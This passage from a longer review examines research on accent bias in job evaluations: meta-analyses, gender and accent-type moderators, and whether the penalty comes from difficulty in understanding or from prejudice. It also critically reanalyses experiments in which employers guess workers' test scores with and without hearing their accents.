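| Maindidze and colleagues | 41 unique effect sizes (120 counting overlapping ones) | 7,596 | 0.46 |
| Freie Universität Berlin | 109 effect sizes from 22 studies, including ratings of competence and warmth | 3,615 | 0.51 |

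The three teams searched the same small literature and must have found many of the same experiments, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

With a penalty of d = 0.46, a randomly chosen rating of a standard-accented candidate will be higher than one of a non-standard-accented candidate about 63% of the time. The penalty matters more when employers are selective. Suppose both groups' ratings are normally distributed with the same spread. A firm that accepts only candidates whose ratings would put them in the top 10% of standard-accented applicants would accept about 4% of applicants with non-standard accents.

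That comparison probably overstates the effect on a real shortlist. In most of these experiments all the candidates give equally good answers, so the ratings vary only because listeners and voices do. Real candidates also vary in quality, which spreads the ratings out and makes the same penalty smaller relative to that spread. If a one-point penalty is d = 0.46, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. If differences in quality add a variance of 4, the standard deviation rises to about 3 points and d falls to 0.34. Then about 5% would get in, which is still half the rate for standard accents.

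Averages can also overstate the penalty if studies that find none are less likely to be published. Meta-analysts test for this by, for example, checking whether small studies report suspiciously large effects. Schulte's team ran such checks and found that publication bias had only a limited influence on its results.

The average also doesn't show how much the penalty varies. Maindidze and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true penalty differs between studies because of the accents, jobs and listeners involved. If those true penalties had a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, an average of 0.46 would be consistent with almost no penalty in some settings and a penalty of about 0.9 in others. To explain this variation, meta-analysts look for moderators, which are study features associated with larger or smaller effects.

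### Who pays the penalty

The meta-analyses agree more on gender than on any other moderator. Maindidze and colleagues found a larger penalty for women than for men, particularly when most of the evaluators were women. Spence and colleagues also found a larger penalty for women, but with a wider gap between women and men. In an article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jessica Spence reports that listeners judged men equally whatever their accent.

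In an Australian study described in ANU's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women*, 153 native English speakers in professional jobs rated 30 voices. They rated Anglo women highest and women with non-Anglo accents lowest, but accent made no difference to how they rated men. The clips weren't scripted, so what the women said may have affected their ratings.

Men can also be penalized for their accents. All eight of Teló and colleagues' speakers were men, and the native Spanish speakers among them lost 7 points. Women with accents are not always penalized. Hideg and colleagues describe their own Canadian experiment, in which listeners found women with a Mandarin accent warmer than women with a native accent and rated them more hireable in feminine industries, though not in masculine ones.

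The sources disagree about whether the penalty depends on the type of accent. Spence and colleagues found a larger penalty for foreign accents than for regional ones, while the SPSP article reports no prejudice against regional accents. But its example compares American-accented with British-accented English. Both are standard accents in their own countries, so the comparison provides little evidence about how a London law firm would treat an applicant with an Estuary accent. Maindidze and colleagues found no significant difference between types of accent.

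Schulte's team found no evidence that human resources managers were less biased than other people, or that evaluators who spoke a non-standard variety themselves were less biased against candidates who did. The finding about managers makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as the prejudices of students. But the professionals in these experiments also judged short recordings. If their experience mainly helps them learn more from a long interview or a work sample, these experiments would not show it.

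The Berlin researchers recommend structured interviews, with fixed questions about the job and ratings based on the content of the answers. This is sensible, but fixed questions can't be the whole remedy, because the candidates in their studies gave identical answers and listeners still rated them differently.

### Difficulty in understanding, and prejudice

Spence and colleagues give two explanations for the penalty. The processing-fluency explanation is that a non-standard accent makes a speaker harder to follow, and evaluators mark the candidate down because the job requires clear communication. The prejudice explanation is that the accent identifies the candidate as an outsider, and evaluators value outsiders less.

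Each of the psychologists' explanations covers two of the economists' categories. An employer who correctly foresees that customers will struggle to understand a candidate is using accurate statistical discrimination, while one who finds the listening tiring and concludes that the answer was poor is misreading the evidence. Prejudice can mean disliking a group, which no test score will change, or underestimating its abilities, which a test score might correct. Even clear evidence for one of the psychologists' explanations would therefore not show how better evidence of competence affects the penalty.

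If accented speakers are penalized because they are hard to understand, the penalty should be larger in experiments where the accented speaker was much harder to understand. Neither Spence and colleagues nor Maindidze and colleagues found this pattern. Maindidze and colleagues also found no difference by accent strength.

The best evidence for the fluency explanation is that Spence and colleagues found a larger penalty for jobs that require a lot of communication. But an employer who looks down on an accent may also be especially reluctant to put the speaker in front of clients. And Maindidze and colleagues found no effect of how much speaking the job required.

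Other moderators fit prejudice better than difficulty in understanding the speaker. In Spence and colleagues' analysis, the penalty grew with the gap in perceived social status, which here includes how competent and intelligent the candidates seemed. The penalty was also larger for women, and it isn't obvious why an accent would be harder to understand in a woman's voice than in a man's. Spence suggests that people expect women to be good communicators and so are harder on those they think fall short. The larger penalty for foreign accents does less to separate the two explanations, because a foreign accent is likely to be both harder to follow and a clearer sign of an outsider.

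The prejudice seems to be mainly a low opinion of ability. Schulte's team found that speakers with non-standard accents were rated 0.70 lower on competence but only 0.17 lower on warmth. Maindidze and colleagues likewise found that stereotypes of low competence predicted the penalty strongly, and stereotypes of coldness less so. Good evidence of competence, such as a legal reasoning test, would directly address doubts about whether candidates could do the job, but not a perception that they were unfriendly.

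Comparisons between studies are weak evidence about causes, however. Studies with hard-to-understand speakers may also differ from other studies in country, job and type of listener, and with a few dozen studies it is easy to miss a real relationship. Looking at individual listeners helps.

### What individual listeners do

Teló and colleagues played each recording twice. Listeners rated how strong the accent was and how easy the speaker was to understand after the first playing, and employability after the second. The researchers used ease of understanding as their measure of processing fluency.

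In this study, each 10-point drop in ease of understanding went with a drop of about 4 points in employability. The strength of the accent made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for ease of understanding. Native English speakers averaged 85 for ease of understanding and native Spanish speakers 63. At 0.4 points of employability for each point of ease, that 22-point difference would lower the Spanish speakers' employability ratings by almost 9 points, more than the whole penalty of 7.3.

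This seems to contradict the meta-analyses, but the two can be reconciled. Both ratings come from the same listener within a few minutes, and a listener who dislikes a speaker may give low marks for everything, including clarity. Spence warns in the SPSP article that people may also say a candidate is hard to understand because that sounds better than admitting a prejudice. In either case, the two ratings would be correlated across listeners even if the penalty were no larger in studies where the speakers really were hard to understand.

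How easy a speaker seems to understand also depends on more than the sound of the speech. Teló and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took a listening test with a strongly accented speaker. Participants who were told they had done well found the same speech easier to understand and thought better of the speaker.

Teló and colleagues' new question was whether some listeners penalise a speaker more than others do for being equally hard to understand. They asked listeners how far they agreed that an accent reveals important things about a person, and that people can get rid of their accents if they want to. They called these beliefs essentialist and averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. Listeners with higher scores did not find speakers any harder to understand, but they penalised speakers more for being hard to understand.

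Based on the coefficients, a listener one standard deviation above the average belief score would rate a speaker of average clarity about 6 points lower on employability than a listener one standard deviation below it. The gap shrinks as speakers become easier to understand. It is about 9 points for a speaker 25 points harder to understand than average, and about 3 points for one 25 points easier.

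This finding is tentative. Teló and colleagues were reanalysing data from an earlier study, and the interaction between beliefs and ease of understanding explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings. Listeners answered the belief questions after rating the speakers, so some may have endorsed the beliefs to justify a low rating. The effect was also no stronger for the native Spanish speakers than for the native English speakers, although one might expect it to be if the beliefs were about foreign accents. People who score high on the belief questions may just be less forgiving of anyone who is hard to follow.

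### Bad connections and bad microphones

A cleaner test of the fluency explanation is to make a speaker harder to listen to without changing the accent. Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues (2018) did this in *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, using simulated Skype interviews for a legal secretary job. Four actors each recorded one interview of about two minutes, and the researchers made a second version of each in which the picture occasionally froze and the sound had static. Viewers could still hear every word. This is like a matched guise, since the candidate's performance is identical in both versions.

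Each of the 97 participants watched all four candidates, two with a good connection and two with a poor one. They rated the candidates with a good connection 6.91 out of 10 for hireability and the others 6.31, a gap of d = 0.42. Connection quality had no clear effect on how likeable the candidates seemed.

In a second experiment, the researchers warned 96 new participants that video quality can affect assessments and asked them not to let it. The gap in assessments was d = 0.47. A warning may help a little more with accents. Hideg and colleagues describe research in which listeners found factual statements less credible when a non-native speaker made them, but partly overcame this once they knew about the effect.

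The warning in the video experiment may have failed because participants didn't notice the effect on themselves, or because they thought the poor connection was a fair reason to mark someone down, since a well-prepared candidate would have tested it. The second explanation is similar to a pattern in Teló and colleagues' belief scale, where people who think speakers can change their accents are more likely to hold the difficulty against them.

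Poor sound quality alone seems to lower listeners' ratings of a speaker. Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone* reports on experiments by Robert Walter-Terrill, Joan Danielle Ongchoco and Brian Scholl, published in 2025, with more than 5,100 listeners. Some heard a clear recording and others heard the same recording made tinny, as if through a cheap laptop microphone. Listeners rated the speaker less hireable, less intelligent and less credible when the recording was tinny, even if the voice was computer-generated.

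The effect may be smaller than those experiments suggest. Barnstone repeated the hiring experiment with 248 people and found a difference of d = 0.14, which could easily be chance. The original experiments found 0.35 with a human voice and 0.43 with a computer voice. The sample was small, and the margin of error runs from about −0.13 to 0.41, so Barnstone's result doesn't rule out the original one for human voices.

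The experiments show that poor listening conditions can lower a candidate's rating even when there is no group to be prejudiced against. The similar penalties for a bad connection (0.42) and an accent (0.46) do not establish that effort explains the whole accent penalty, because the first figure depends on how much the researchers degraded the recordings. More static would presumably have produced a larger penalty.

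If the accent penalty works in the same way, it comes partly from evaluators' biased judgment of spoken answers, and we would expect them to mark an accented candidate down less for a written answer than for a spoken one.

### How much the evaluators knew

Almost all these accent experiments measure the gap between candidates who appear equally qualified. But they give every evaluator the same amount of information, usually very little. Teló and colleagues' recordings lasted 41 seconds on average, and Levon and colleagues' clips were about half as long. The meta-analyses therefore average penalties measured with little evidence, and can't show how the penalty changes as the evidence improves. They also can't distinguish evaluators who underrate a group's ability from evaluators who dislike its accent, since both can produce the same gap after a short clip.

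The moderators in the meta-analyses don't show much about whether better evidence of competence reduces the accent penalty. Maindidze and colleagues found that interview modality, such as audio or video, had no significant effect on the penalty. But seeing a candidate's face as well as hearing the voice adds little evidence about whether the person can do the job. Fiechter and colleagues say they don't know how much a bad connection would matter if evaluators also had a résumé and letters of recommendation.

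A few experiments have varied what the evaluator knows about the speaker. In *Familiarity Determines Whether Accent Affects Attitudes and Behaviors of the Listener*, 26 Chinese students made hiring decisions about classmates and strangers, and the effect of accent depended on whether they knew the speaker. The sample was tiny, with only two speakers of each kind. Classmates may also like one another, so it's unclear whether the difference came from knowing the speakers' abilities or from being fond of them.

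Other researchers have varied how well the speaker performs. *Accent Bias in Professional Evaluations* cites a Canadian study by Teló and others in which accent bias depended on the speaker's demonstrated performance and on the prestige of the job. The same paper reports a replication in Brazil with native speakers of Portuguese and Spanish. Listeners there did not consistently rate the native Portuguese speakers as more competent, so good performance had less of a penalty to remove.

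## What happens when employers see a test score

Taveras and colleagues tested fairly directly whether evidence of ability reduces the accent penalty. They paid people to guess how strangers had done on a test, then showed some of the guessers part of each stranger's score. Because the researchers had the real results, they could reward accurate guesses and check whether the strangers with accents had done worse.

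### Seventy-two workers and 1,472 employers

The researchers first recruited 522 people living in the United States to act as workers. Each read aloud the short paragraph about drinks, ice cream and the colour yellow, and took two 15-question tests, with 20 seconds per question. The maths test covered arithmetic and algebra and used as few words as possible. The verbal test was multiple choice and covered vocabulary and logic.

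The researchers chose 72 of these 522 people. Half had a foreign accent and half did not, and each half had equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Hispanic and White workers. The researchers identified accents with ELSA, an English-coaching app that scores recordings by how close they come to the speech of native speakers of American English. They counted a worker as accented if the app scored either the worker's pronunciation or intonation below 90%.

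Another 1,472 people then acted as employers. Each dealt with only one of the two tests and knew its average score. For every worker, they saw a short CV listing age, gender, ethnicity and education, and listened to the paragraph about drinks. Some employers, chosen at random, heard the worker's own reading after software had replaced the voice with a stock one but kept the accent. The rest heard a computer read the paragraph in the same stock voice with an American accent.

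Both groups of employers had the same facts about the same workers, but only one group could hear their accents. To measure the effect of hearing an accent, the researchers took the gap between accented and unaccented workers in that group and subtracted the gap in the other group. The gap among employers who couldn't hear the accents was close to zero, so the two sets of CVs were about equally impressive.

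Employers made two kinds of decision, a design Taveras and colleagues took from Bohren and colleagues. The first was to guess how many questions a worker had answered correctly. Employers could win $4.20 for an exact guess. If they were off by one, they had an 89% chance of winning it, and the chance fell quickly with larger errors.

The second was to name the highest wage they would pay to hire the worker. The computer then drew a random wage between $0 and $2.10. If it was no higher than the employer's limit, the employer hired the worker at that wage and received 14 cents for every question the worker had answered correctly. Under these rules employers do best by naming their true limit, so an employer who expects 10 correct answers should name $1.40.

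In the first version of the experiment, 883 employers guessed the scores of 12 workers and made offers for 12 others, without seeing any scores. In the second, 589 employers also began with 12 guesses. The researchers then told these employers that they would now see each worker's score on five of the 15 questions, and that the researchers had chosen the same five for every worker. The employers made six more guesses and six offers with those scores shown.

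### Lower guesses and lower offers

Before seeing any scores, employers who could hear the accents guessed that accented workers had answered 0.33 fewer maths questions and 0.66 fewer verbal questions correctly than unaccented workers. Both gaps are at least four times their standard errors, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The maths gap is more surprising because employers had seen a sample question and could tell that the test needed very little English.

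Employers also offered accented workers less, by 3.0 cents for maths (3.5%) and 7.2 cents for verbal skills (7.9%). These gaps are modest compared with the effect of a bachelor's degree, which raised the average offer by 28 cents in maths and 23 cents in verbal skills.

Part of the gap may have been due to reading speed. The software preserved each worker's reading speed as well as their accent, and employers guessed lower when the clip was longer. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the clip and the paragraph, the gaps in guesses fell to 0.23 in maths and 0.53 in verbal skills. The gaps in pay offers roughly halved, to 3.9 cents in verbal skills and 1.4 cents in maths, though the maths gap could easily be due to chance. Taveras and colleagues describe these results as similar to their main ones, but about half of the pay penalty may have been for reading slowly.

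### What changed when employers saw a score

In the second version, employers saw scores on five questions. This offset about 40% of the accent gap in their maths guesses and about 4% of the gap in their verbal guesses, but neither change was statistically significant.

The table shows how hearing an accent affected offers, in cents. The middle column converts the gap in employers' guesses into money at 14 cents a question, and the last column shows the gap in their actual offers. Standard errors are in brackets. A minus sign means that employers offered accented workers more.

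| Test | Gap implied by guesses | Gap in actual offers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, no score shown | 3.1 (1.4) | 3.0 (1.5) |
| Verbal, no score shown | 10.0 (1.6) | 7.2 (1.7) |
| Maths, score shown | 4.7 (3.9) | −5.4 (4.4) |
| Verbal, score shown | 8.7 (4.2) | 10.2 (4.1) |

Taveras and colleagues conclude that a test score can remove the accent penalty for a skill that needs little English, but that for verbal skills the accent may outweigh even an informative score. They suggest that employers treat an accent as direct evidence of poor English, although every worker read almost the same words aloud.

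The offers are weaker evidence for this than the table might suggest. The maths gap with scores shown is too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 3 cents, the same as without scores. The two versions of the experiment also used different people at different times, and employers in the second version never made an offer without a score, so some of the difference between the versions may come from who took part. In the first 12 guesses, when the task was identical in both versions, the accent gap in maths was 0.22 points among employers in the first version and 0.50 among those in the second.

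The verbal gap appears to grow when employers see a test score, from 7.2 to 10.2 cents, but this is probably an accident of the sample, because some employers bid higher than others. Comparing each employer's offers only with that employer's other offers gives a verbal gap of 7.1 cents without scores and 6.0 cents with them.

### Looking for dislike in the offers

Employers who dislike accented workers still have reason to guess their scores accurately, but may be unwilling to hire them, so dislike should make the gap in offers larger than the gap in guesses implies. When employers saw no scores, the two gaps were almost the same in maths, and the verbal gap was smaller in offers than in guesses. Taveras and colleagues read this as evidence that the penalty came from employers' beliefs.

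Employers bid cautiously for every worker, which complicates the researchers' comparison. The average offer was 85 cents in maths, where employers' guesses implied 116, and 91 cents in verbal skills, where they implied 128. If employers discounted every worker's value by the same proportion, their guesses would predict accent gaps of 2.3 cents in maths and 7.1 cents in verbal skills. These are close to the 3.0 and 7.2 cents that the researchers found, so the conclusion still holds.

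Employers' guesses explained the gap in bids less well once employers could see scores. They then bid only about 55% of what their verbal guesses implied, which predicts a gap of just under 5 cents, but the actual gap was 10.2 cents. The margin of error is wide enough that the difference could be chance, but some of it could also reflect dislike.

Dislike also had little chance to affect choices in this setting, because employers were buying a stranger's test result and would never meet the person. A recruiter, by contrast, may not want to share an office with someone or may worry about putting them in front of clients. Taveras and colleagues accept that longer and more realistic contact could make dislike matter more and widen the gap.

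### Were the employers wrong about accented workers?

In Taveras and colleagues' data, the accented workers had done worse, by 0.92 questions in maths and 0.81 in verbal skills. Employers had expected gaps of 0.33 and 0.66, so if anything they underestimated the difference. These figures seem to contradict the paper's further claim that employers took accent as a worse sign of ability than it is.

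| Workers | Maths, real gap | Maths, believed gap | Verbal, real gap | Verbal, believed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Asian | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Hispanic | 1.83 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| White | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 0.59 |

Employers clearly overestimated the gap in only one case, the verbal scores of Hispanic workers. In maths they ranked the three groups in the right order. But each group has only 12 accented and 12 unaccented workers, so one or two people could change these figures a lot.

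The main evidence for inaccurate beliefs is a statistical test. The researchers re-estimated the accent gap in employers' guesses, adjusting for each worker's real score. They reasoned that the gap should shrink if employers were responding to true differences in ability. It hardly moved, staying at 0.33 in maths and 0.66 in verbal skills, and they took this as a sign that employers' beliefs were mistaken.

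But the gap would have stayed the same however accurate the employers were. If everyone who heard an accent had known the true difference and lowered their maths guess by exactly 0.92, employers who couldn't hear accents would not have lowered theirs, so the measured effect of hearing the accent would be 0.92. Adjusting for real scores can't reduce that effect, because the researchers decided at random who heard which recording, and each worker has the same real score in either one. This adjustment therefore can't show whether employers were perfectly informed or badly misinformed.

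Taveras and colleagues also argue that guesses hardly tracked individual scores. For each extra question a worker had answered correctly, the maths guess rose by only 0.02 and the verbal guess didn't rise. That is to be expected from people who had only a CV and a recording about ice cream. They couldn't tell which accented workers had scored well, but they could still be right about the group's average.

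Neither the main text nor the appendix explains why employers' beliefs should count as too negative when the gaps they expected were smaller than the real ones. The closest the researchers come is to point out that the real verbal and maths gaps were about the same size, while employers believed the verbal gap was twice as large. This is a fair criticism, but the employers' mistake was to expect too small a gap in maths.

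On average, the employers were not too pessimistic about the 72 workers in the experiment, and their pay depended on those workers. They could still have been too pessimistic about accented workers in general. The real gaps between the accented and unaccented workers in the experiment have standard errors of 0.83 in maths and 0.43 in verbal skills, so the gaps in general could be close to zero or twice as large. The researchers also picked the 72 workers partly for being typical of their category, which makes it harder to say what a random sample would have shown.

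A stricter comparison would use the real gap between accented and other workers with matching CVs, because employers could see education and age. This would probably make little difference overall, since 58% of the accented workers and 61% of the others had a degree. It could matter for White workers. Among them, 42% of those with accents and 67% of the others had a degree, so employers would have been able to see some of the real gap on the CVs.

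Employers had accurate beliefs but still treated some accented workers unfairly, because they marked down people with high scores before seeing any evidence. But the results look more like accurate statistical discrimination, or a weaker form of it, than like the exaggerated stereotype the researchers describe.

### How far should five questions have moved the employers?

Taveras and colleagues call the five-question score "highly informative" and are struck that it did so little to narrow the verbal gap. Whether employers gave it too little weight depends on how informative it was. The researchers don't calculate this, but their published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate.

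Part of the effect of seeing a score is arithmetic. The employer is guessing a total out of 15 and now knows the result for five of those questions. If an accented and an unaccented worker both got three out of five, their totals can differ only because of the other ten. So even an employer who learned nothing about ability from the five questions should expect a gap one-third smaller than before.

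The five answers may also show how a worker is likely to do on the other ten. How much they show depends on the signal weight, w. To separate ability from luck, suppose that all the questions on a test are equally hard. If the workers were also equally able, their scores would differ only by luck, like the number of heads in 15 tosses of a weighted coin. The variance would then be:

variance from luck alone = 15 × p × (1 − p)

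On the maths test, workers got an average of 47% of the questions right. Luck alone would give their scores a variance of 3.7. The actual variance was 12.5 (a standard deviation of 3.53), so workers clearly differed in ability.

On the verbal test, the probability of a correct answer (p) was 0.66, and luck alone would give a variance of 3.4. The actual variance was also 3.4 (a standard deviation of 1.84). As far as these figures show, the verbal scores varied no more than they would have if all 72 workers had been equally good and differed only in their luck at guessing.

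For the maths test, the variance that luck doesn't explain is 8.7. Dividing this by 15 × 14 gives 0.042, the variance in the share of questions that workers could be expected to get right. Luck on a five-question test adds (0.249 − 0.042) / 5, which is also 0.042, where 0.249 is p × (1 − p). So w = 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.042) = 0.5. For the verbal test, w is almost zero.

Since only ten of the 15 questions are still unknown, a rational employer keeps this share of the original gap:

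share of gap remaining = 10/15 × (1 − w)

A rational employer would have cut the believed gap by about 67% in maths and 33% in verbal skills. The employers cut it by 40% in maths and 4% in verbal skills.

| Test | Cut by a rational employer | Actual cut | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 67% | 40% | −80% to 160% |
| Verbal | 33% | 4% | −100% to 110% |

Employers fell short by roughly 30 percentage points in both subjects, but the estimates are too imprecise to conclude much from this. The last column, which uses the published standard errors, shows that the data are compatible with the score removing the whole gap in either subject or widening it. They are also compatible with perfectly rational employers.

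The estimate assumes that the questions were equally hard, but they weren't. If some are much easier than others, luck explains less of the variation and w is higher. But if the share of workers answering each verbal question correctly had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rational cut would rise only from 33% to 38%.

The five-question scores provide another check. Their variance in verbal skills was about 1.2, which is again what luck alone would produce. In maths, the variance was larger than expected from the 15-question scores, which implies a w of about 0.7 and a rational cut of about 80%. The maths employers may therefore have fallen further short of the rational cut than the table shows.

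The calculation assumes that a rational employer also knows how widely scores vary. The real employers knew only the average score and had seen one sample question. They could not tell that the verbal test hardly separated strong workers from weak ones, so it would be harsh to blame them for misjudging it.

Across accented and unaccented workers together, employers seem to have used the verbal score about right and given the maths score too little weight. Taveras and colleagues argue instead that employers underused the score in verbal skills but not in maths. Each extra correct answer among the five raised employers' guesses of the total by about 0.9 questions in both subjects. In verbal skills the right amount is about 1, because an extra correct answer adds one to the total but barely helps predict the worker's other answers. In maths it is about 2, or a little less after allowing for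 what the employer could already infer from the CV, because a worker who does well on the five will probably do well on the rest.

The verbal score was also misleading because the five questions the researchers picked were harder than the verbal questions as a whole. Workers got 51% of those five right, compared with 66% of all the verbal questions. After employers saw the scores, their average verbal guess fell from 9.9, the true average, to 8.3. The five maths questions were typical of the maths test, and the average maths guess improved from 8.7 to 7.1, the true average.

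For these reasons, the verbal result is weak evidence that an accent outweighs good evidence of ability. A test can reduce the accent penalty only if able people reliably score higher on it, and they didn't on this one. The experiment doesn't show how employers would respond to a verbal test that met this condition.

### High scorers with accents

Taveras and colleagues looked separately at workers who got at least three of the five questions right. If the penalty came from a lack of information, they expected it to shrink as the score rose.

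In maths, low scorers with an accent received about 4 cents less than low scorers without one, a difference that could be chance. High scorers with an accent received about 16 cents more than high scorers without one. In verbal skills, the accent penalty was about 10 cents for low scorers and 11 cents for high scorers.

The researchers take the verbal pattern as a further sign that accent dominated the score. But the weighting formula predicts the same pattern, because equal scores cancel out however high they are. Ordinary guessing therefore produces a constant gap, so the gap is little evidence of whether employers gave the score too little weight.

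The maths result is odd, since a low opinion of a group can't by itself lead an employer to pay its high scorers more. The researchers suggest that employers overcompensated. Perhaps a strong score impressed employers more when they had expected the person to do badly, or perhaps they gave more credit for a result achieved in a second language. Either would mean that employers read the same score differently depending on the accent, this time in the accented worker's favour.

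This finding is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The extra amount for accented high scorers was 20 cents, with a standard error of 8, and it was one of many comparisons in the paper. It appeared among Hispanic and White workers but not Asian workers. The appendix also shows that the gains from the maths score went mainly to accented workers with degrees.

### Competing against a voice

The verbal penalty in the American experiment was about twice the maths penalty, which suggests that listeners treat an accent as stronger evidence about some abilities than others. An earlier experiment in Germany suggests the same for regional accents. Heblich, Lameli and Riener (2015), in *The Effect of Perceived Regional Accents on Individual Economic Behavior*, asked people to bet on their own performance against a man they knew only by his voice.

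The men were two students, one from Thuringia in eastern Germany and one from Bavaria in the south. Each recorded the same 81-word accident report twice, once in standard German and once in his regional accent, as in a matched-guise study. The listeners were 342 students at the University of Jena, in Thuringia. Heblich and colleagues analysed the 167 who had grown up in Thuringia or neighbouring Saxony with parents from the same area. These listeners would hear the Bavarian accent as an outsider's, unlike the Thuringian accent of their home region.

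Each participant heard one of the four recordings and then did four tasks that the speaker had already done: adding two-digit numbers, solving logic puzzles, putting words in order to make sentences, and memorising a list of words. Before each task they chose one of three ways to be paid. They could earn €0.50 for every correct answer. They could share, and be paid for the average of their own score and the speaker's. Or they could compete, and earn €1.40 for every correct answer if they beat him and €0.20 if they didn't.

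Participants chose to compete against the Bavarian 17% of the time when he spoke standard German and 31% of the time when he used his Bavarian accent. The Thuringian's accent made little difference, with 19% competing against him when he used his regional accent and 21% when he spoke standard German. Each man had only one set of results, so his real ability was the same whichever accent a participant heard.

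Heblich and colleagues found that participants competed more often against people with a Bavarian accent in the logic and sentence tasks, but found no such effect in arithmetic or memory. They offer two explanations. Participants may have thought that logic and sentence-building depend on a command of language. Or they may have relied on stereotypes for unfamiliar tasks but not for arithmetic, where school had taught them that other people are sometimes better.

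Heblich and colleagues interpret the choice to compete as a sign that participants felt cleverer than the outsider, but the payments make that reading less certain. Competing paid €1.40 for a win and €0.20 for a loss, so on average it paid more than the flat rate of €0.50 whenever the chance of winning was above 25%. Participants who cared only about average earnings should have competed even if they expected to lose two times out of three. They competed in less than a quarter of their choices, so most of them must have disliked the risk or the contest. The Bavarian accent may have made them think less of the speaker or made beating him more appealing. Competing could not reduce his pay, which the researchers had already settled, but people can enjoy winning against an outsider.

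The evidence also comes from only two voices, so the result may reflect this particular Bavarian more than his accent. Participants never learned how well he had done, so the experiment can't show whether his score would have changed their minds. It does show that people may hold an accent against a speaker even when it is from their own country and easy to follow, but that they don't necessarily do so when they grew up with it.

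### Other information about the speaker

Employers often know something about an applicant's background before they know anything about their ability. *Accents as Capital* (Fergusson, Garbiras-Díaz and Weintraub, 2026) reports a survey experiment in Colombia that tested whether background information removes the advantage of a prestigious accent. In the experiment, 6,000 adults saw pairs of profiles, each with a recorded introduction in a high-class or low-class accent and a randomly assigned income and education.

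Respondents were 5 to 16 percentage points more likely to choose the person with the high-class accent as a friend, business partner, colleague or boss. Fergusson and colleagues conclude that guesses about income and education can't be the whole reason. But income and education are only rough guides to whether someone would make a good colleague, so respondents could still have been using the accent to guess ability. They could also simply have preferred people from a higher class. The preference for the high-class accent was stronger among better-off respondents. High-class foreign accents brought no advantage, perhaps because Colombians couldn't recognise them as high-class.

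*The effect of accent on wages and employment*, a British trial, tests whether the accent penalty depends on the type of job when evaluators have stronger evidence of ability. Participants judge applicants for a sales job and an IT job, and every applicant has a report of strong past performance from a previous employer. If accent counts against people mainly in jobs that depend on language, the penalty should be larger in sales. The researchers planned to recruit 950 people and collect their answers between June and September 2026.

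Because every applicant has the same good report, the trial can measure how large a penalty remains with the report, but not how much the report reduced it. The trial may also be too small to show whether the penalty differs between the two jobs. The researchers expect to detect a wage gap between accents of about 4%, but they could detect a difference in that gap between the jobs only if it were about 9 percentage points. In the American experiment, the gap was 3.5% for maths and 7.9% for verbal skills, a difference of 4.4 points.

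## What happens when evaluators judge good and poor answers

An interview answer, unlike a test score, comes in the speaker's accent, which may make the answer itself seem worse. To test for this bias, researchers record good and poor answers in several accents and check whether listeners can still tell them apart.

### What the design can show

Suppose the law-firm recruiter, who expects a 7 from RP speakers and a 6 from Estuary speakers, asks speakers of both accents about contract and tort. A good answer is worth 8 out of 10 and a poor one 4, and the recruiter gives the answer and the group average equal weight (w = 0.5). An RP speaker gets 7.5 for a good answer and 5.5 for a poor one, while an Estuary speaker gets 7 and 5. The Estuary speaker scores half a point lower in both cases, a pattern statisticians call a main effect of accent.

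If the recruiter trusts answers in an Estuary accent less and gives them a weight of 0.25, the Estuary speaker gets 6.5 for the good answer and 5.5 for the poor one. The accent lowers the score by a full point when the answer is good and has no effect when it is poor. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the accent changes how much a good answer helps. The opposite interaction is also possible. A recruiter might blame an RP speaker's poor answer on nerves but take the same answer in an Estuary accent as proof of weakness.

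| Pattern | RP, good answer | Estuary, good answer | RP, poor answer | Estuary, poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of accent | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Main effect | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Good answers earn less credit | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Poor answers earn more blame | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

In each of the last three rows, the Estuary speaker loses half a point on average, so a study that reported only the average rating for each accent would show the same accent gap in all three. But a firm that hires anyone rated 7 or more would turn away the able Estuary speaker only when good answers earn less credit.

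In *Methods for the study of accent bias and access to elite professions*, Sharma, Levon and colleagues explain why the British project's lawyer experiment used both good and poor answers. A listener may prefer one accent and still pick the right candidate, so they wanted to know whether a poor answer in RP could be rated above a better one in a less prestigious accent. They took the idea partly from a well-known American experiment in which better résumés brought noticeably more callbacks to applicants with White-sounding names but not to those with African-American-sounding names.

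The design has two limits. First, a main effect of accent could have more than one cause, since either dislike or low expectations can lower the Estuary speaker's rating by half a point. Second, the good and poor answers both last 20 seconds, so they give listeners the same amount of evidence. Crossing accent with answer quality therefore tests whether listeners misread or distrust evidence, but not whether the accent penalty shrinks when they have more of it.

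### From accent names to recorded voices

Before playing anyone a recording, the Accent Bias in Britain team asked 827 people to rate 38 accents by name alone, on scales from 1 to 7 for prestige and pleasantness, so participants could only report stereotypes. "Queen's English", Edinburgh and participants' own accents came near the top for prestige. Birmingham came last, and Liverpool, Cockney, Indian and Afro-Caribbean were all in the bottom ten. Levon and colleagues found much the same order in similar surveys from about 15 and 50 years earlier, though the gap between top and bottom had narrowed slightly.

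The team then asked 1,062 people from all four nations of the UK to rate applicants for a job at a law firm. Each participant heard ten answers, two in each of five accents: RP, Estuary English, Multicultural London English, General Northern English (a middle-class northern accent) and the working-class urban accent of West Yorkshire.

The differences between accents were much smaller than in the survey of names. Listeners over about 45 rated the two working-class London accents lower than the rest, while younger listeners rated all five about equally. Levon and colleagues doubt that this means accent bias is dying out with the older generation, because an earlier survey found the same age pattern. They think it more likely that people absorb the hierarchy of accents as they get older and enter the workforce.

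The project report says that people judged RP speakers better informed and more suitable for professional work. But a poster by Levon, Sharma and colleagues on the 846 listeners in England reports no significant effect of accent across the whole sample. A penalty appeared only among older listeners in the South, who marked down both London accents, and older listeners in the Midlands, who marked down Multicultural London English.

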